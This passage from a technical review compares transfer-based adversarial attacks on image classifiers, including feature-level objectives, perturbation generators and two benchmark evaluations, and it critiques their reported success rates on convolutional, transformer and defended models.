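| Original generator | 11 convolutional victims | 6 transformers | Birds, cars and aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit loss | −13.4 | +0.1 | −15.1 |
| Feature distance | −8.0 | −3.6 | −9.2 |
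| Feature cosine | −1.4 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| PDCL | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The weaker generators gain the most, and in every row the gains are smaller against transformers than against convolutional victims. Jeong and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on transformers to the convolutional surrogate, whose features differ more from a transformer's than from those of another convolutional network.

The gain on the cosine-trained generator across architectures may be chance. In the main comparison, the constraint reduced accuracy from 45.2% to 44.1% (lower is better), but the average over three retraining runs with different random seeds was 46.1%, slightly worse than with no constraint. On birds, cars and aircraft the gain remained, with 47.6% accuracy compared with 51.1% without the constraint. The gains on the distance-trained generator are much larger than the variation between seeds.

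The proposed reason is also uncertain. Jeong and colleagues argue that attacks transfer better when the overlap with the object varies less from block to block. Adding the constraint reduced this variation for five of the six generators they tested. For the distance-trained generator, the variation rose from 2.59 to 2.98, yet that generator improved by more than 6 points on average across the 21 victim models.

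### Self-supervised transformers as surrogates

A generator can also train against transformers that were trained without class labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) does this with dSVA, a method that uses two such networks at once.

DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of an image. According to *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, DINO's features capture more of an image's structure and MAE's more of its texture, and a perturbation that disrupts both sets of features fools convolutional networks, transformers and MLP networks.

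If so, a convolutional classifier shares features with transformers that have a different architecture and were trained without its class labels. These shared features would then come mainly from the photographs. The result doesn't separate the effect of the missing labels from that of the transformer design. Separating them would require training a generator against a transformer of the same design that had learned from ordinary labels.

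### What training on many images reveals

A per-image attack can exploit errors that the surrogate happens to make near one photograph. A generator uses the same parameters for every image, so it must learn one rule that disturbs the surrogate's features across more than a million photographs, and errors specific to single images largely average out. Unlike a per-image attack, it must also work on images it never saw in training. Its success on aircraft and birds suggests that the rule targets features useful well beyond ImageNet's classes.

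Training on many images doesn't remove the surrogate's own biases, however. If VGG-16 responds to a certain texture in every photograph and other networks don't, the generator will learn to produce that texture. Averaging over several surrogates might correct this. The specialised classifiers may also be less independent than they look. Their datasets are small, so developers usually start such networks from ImageNet weights, and networks trained this way inherit some of the features they share.

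The generator might also have learned a pattern that harms most networks whatever the image shows. Swapping the perturbations between images would test this. If the perturbation made for a bird works as well on a car, the generator has found a general weakness in how networks process texture. If it works much worse, the generator is responding to the features of each image, which is closer to what Nakka and Salzmann had in mind.

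## What feature-level objectives add when tested under one protocol

Published gains for feature-level attacks are hard to compare because papers use different surrogates, images, layers and numbers of steps. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues standardizes the basic settings. Every attack gets the same 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16, and most use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks take ten steps and targeted ones take 300. Attacks use the MI-FGSM update unless they have their own.

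The undefended victim models are three other convolutional networks and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer). There are also five defences. Two are an adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before it is classified.

### Early and recent feature-level attacks

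The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent. The last two columns are means of the individual rates and leave out ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 68.7 | 12.8 | 38.1 | 29.4 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 12.6 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 19.5 | 40.4 | 31.9 |
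| DANAA | 86.3 | 23.4 | 57.7 | 43.0 |
| Random Patch Attack | 85.8 | 35.9 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 48.8 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 52.7 | 80.7 | 52.3 |

The Intermediate Level Attack and FIA beat MI-FGSM by 11 and 13 points on VGG-16 but do slightly worse than it on ViT. FIA's deficit on ViT is 19 images out of 1,000, which may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Across the seven undefended victims, the two attacks beat MI-FGSM by 4 and 5 points. FIA's original paper reported a gain of about 25 points over MI-FGSM on ordinary victims.

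BFA is 46 points ahead of MI-FGSM on the same seven victim models. P2FA nearly matches BFA. It is better on the convolutional networks (93.2% compared with 90.4%) and worse on the transformers (69.5% compared with 73.5%). FIA and the Random Patch Attack are 26 points apart even though both lower a fixed weighted sum of one layer's activations, so the choice to attack a hidden layer explains little by itself.

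That gap is suspiciously large, because the supplement to *SMP-Attack* reported a gap of only 6 to 8 points with the same surrogate. The Random Patch Attack scores about the same in both, with 82.7% on convolutional victims and 52.2% on transformers in the benchmark. FIA gets only 59.1% and 24.7%, more than 16 points below its earlier rates. The victims differ somewhat, but the benchmark probably uses poor settings for FIA, perhaps the wrong layer. If so, it understates what FIA adds and overstates the progress since.

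*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* reported a gain of up to 4 points from its regression guide, but in the benchmark the guide averages 36.8%, below the Intermediate Level Attack's 37.7%.

The published averages cover 13 networks and defences, including the surrogate, and some don't match the individual rates in the same row. The Intermediate Level Attack's rates average 39.4%, but its published average is 37.7%. FIA's rates average 41.0%, but its published average is 38.6%. MI-FGSM's published average of 38.3% is correct, so correcting the errors moves the Intermediate Level Attack from below MI-FGSM to above it.

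Including the surrogate in the average can also change how attacks rank. NAA is a point ahead of FIA on the seven undefended victims and level with it on the defences, but it fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, only 84.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for FIA. This puts NAA slightly behind FIA on the recomputed average of all 13 models.

### Beside other kinds of attack

The next table compares BFA with attacks that don't target hidden layers, and with the generator that Nakka and Salzmann trained using a feature-distance loss. MEF searches for an image whose nearby images have similarly high loss. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations.

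| Attack | ViT | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DI²-FGSM | 27.5 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| BFA | 52.7 | 80.7 | 52.3 |
| L2T | 63.2 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 86.7 | 60.3 |
| Feature-distance generator | 53.5 | 87.5 | 52.7 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

BFA easily beats random resizing and padding, the oldest transformation here, but the best output-level attacks beat BFA. OPS is ahead of BFA by 16 points on the undefended victims and 30 points on the defences. The generator does well on convolutional networks, Visformer and Swin, but does no better than BFA on ViT or on the defences.

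Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across families may mislead because the methods aren't mutually exclusive. They recommend comparing attacks within a family and testing how well different families combine. This is fair, since an attacker could run BFA's objective on transformed images. But the benchmark doesn't test combinations, so it can't show whether adding BFA would improve OPS or L2T. A useful test would keep L2T's transformations and replace only the output loss with BFA's objective.

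In the benchmark, the generator trained on feature distance averages 87.5% on the seven victims, compared with 76.7% for an earlier generator trained on an output-level loss. The two also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so the loss may not explain the whole 11-point gap.

### Targeted attacks

The next table gives targeted success rates. Its last three rows are untargeted attacks that the benchmark reuses with a chosen class.

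| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven undefended victims | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 47.6 | 37.7 |
| Perturbation decay | 14.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| BFA | 24.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate representations "consistently outperforms" manipulating the final logits, but their own results contradict this. Clean Feature Mixup does far better than the logit loss, but feature-space fine-tuning does 1.5 points worse, or 5.4 points worse when the surrogate is left out. They count a third method as intermediate, but by their own description it measures distances between logits, and it averages only 11.6%.

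Clean Feature Mixup's own objective is the chosen class's logit, so it isn't evidence for hidden-layer objectives either. In this comparison, no attack that computes its objective from a hidden layer beats the logit loss.

The fine-tuning result is still odd. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning improved a logit attack on ResNet-50 by about 5 points. In the benchmark, success on the surrogate rose from 57.2% to 97.3% while success on the victims fell by more than a third, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had started from the same logit attack. The two rows probably come from different starting attacks, in which case they don't measure what fine-tuning adds.

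BFA and perturbation decay mostly fail on the surrogate itself, where they rarely reach the chosen class. L2T was also designed for untargeted attacks, but it has the highest average of any targeted attack in the benchmark. L2T is a transformation, which can work with any loss, so the attacker only has to change the target label. BFA's weights favor features that many networks share, which doesn't by itself move an image towards a new class.

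### An evaluation that favours the older attacks

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. It used 5,000 images that all four of its undefended convolutional networks classified correctly. Each attack ran with only its core technique, so the feature-level attacks had no added momentum. The table gives some of the success rates. The generator is again Nakka and Salzmann's.

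| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack (clean error) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.1 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 22.6 |
| DI²-FGSM | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 22.9 |
| Activation Attack | 64.1 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 24.9 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 92.6 | 72.3 | 38.3 | 22.6 |
| FIA | 97.1 | 88.4 | 61.8 | 25.1 |
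| NAA | 95.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 24.8 |
| Feature-distance generator | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 23.4 |

Here FIA roughly doubles MI-FGSM's success on ViT, while the 2026 benchmark showed no gain. It also beats DI²-FGSM by 25 points on ViT but trails it by 15 in the benchmark. The two evaluations use the same nominal surrogate and budget, but their results differ on whether the best-known feature-level attack helps against transformers.

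Some of the disagreement may come from the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and then got worse, while the other iterative attacks needed more. They therefore ran momentum attacks for ten steps and the others for 50. The benchmark runs every untargeted attack for ten steps, although its default momentum should reduce the number needed.

The surrogates may also differ despite sharing a name. On Inception-v3, plain PGD reached 43.6% in the first evaluation, while the nearly identical I-FGSM reached 17.7% in the benchmark. Torchvision, a widely used model library, has released new ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, which Wang and colleagues recommend. If one team used the old weights and the other the new, they generated their attacks on different networks. The extra steps could also explain part of the gap.

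Transfer also depends on which layer the attack targets. Zhao and colleagues used the second of ResNet-50's four stages, where attacks had transferred best in their own tests, so their figures for feature-level attacks are somewhat optimistic.

The shared protocol controlled the number of altered copies of the image, which many papers leave uneven. An attack that adds random noise reached 68.6% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for DI²-FGSM with one. DI²-FGSM reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies, so the noise attack's apparent advantage came from the extra gradients.

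With 30 masked copies and 50 steps, FIA needs only 80 gradient computations, while DI²-FGSM needs 250 with five copies at each of 50 steps. FIA is 2 points behind on VGG-19 but far ahead on Inception-v3 and ViT, so extra computation can't explain its lead. This result is probably the best evidence in either evaluation for a hidden-layer objective, although it depends on the favourable layer.

The two evaluations again rank the generators differently. On ViT, the feature-distance generator scores 15 points higher than the output-level one in the benchmark but about 10 points lower in the earlier evaluation (72.5% versus 82.1%).

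### Errors without an attack

The adversarially trained network already misclassifies 22.2% of the clean images, so the 22.1% error under PGD is not due to the attack. FIA adds about 3 points to the clean error, and the Intermediate Level Attack adds less than half a point.

The benchmark has the same problem and gives no clean error rates. I-FGSM fools ViT on only 7.5% of images, yet scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained network and 26.2% on randomised smoothing. Both figures are probably mostly clean error. If they are entirely clean error, these two defences add about 5 percentage points to every attack's overall average and 13 to its average on the five defences. That would leave the differences between attacks' averages unchanged but shrink the ratios between them.

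BFA's 21-point lead over MI-FGSM on the defences is also uneven. More than half of it comes from HGD, the denoiser, where BFA scores 78.0% and MI-FGSM 17.9%. On the adversarially trained network, the lead is 4 points. Changing the surrogate has a larger effect on that network. In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, an output-level attack on an adversarially trained surrogate raised the defended network's error to 62.0%.

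Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates therefore underestimate what an attacker can do to defended models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates by how much, using a game in which the attacker chooses both an attack and a surrogate. Allowing defended surrogates raised the expected loss of accuracy by 4.22 points on ImageNet (2.15 times the loss without them) and by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 (3.73 times).

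### Budget, visibility and deployed systems

A budget of 16 is large, and the gains are smaller at lower budgets. When Zhao and colleagues halved it to 8, FIA's lead over MI-FGSM on ViT fell from 30 points to 9. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar fall for transfer attacks in general. In untargeted tests, the strongest attack averaged 71.9% at a budget of 16 and 14.3% at a budget of 4. The best targeted average was only 11.7%, even at 16.

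Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how conspicuous their changes are. FIA's images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.5, between PGD's 28.1 and MI-FGSM's 24.9. This ratio measures pixel differences and is higher when they are smaller. FIA does much worse on Fréchet inception distance, scoring 139.5 compared with 47.6 for MI-FGSM. That distance compares a trained network's hidden features over two sets of images, so an attack designed to disturb such features may score badly whether or not people notice the change.

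Both evaluations rely mainly on public ImageNet models, but Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, and counted every change in its top label. FIA changed 74% of the labels, MI-FGSM 61%, the Intermediate Level Attack 62% and the feature-distance generator 94%. FIA's 13-point lead over MI-FGSM is about twice the standard error for samples of this size, while the generator's lead over all three is much clearer.
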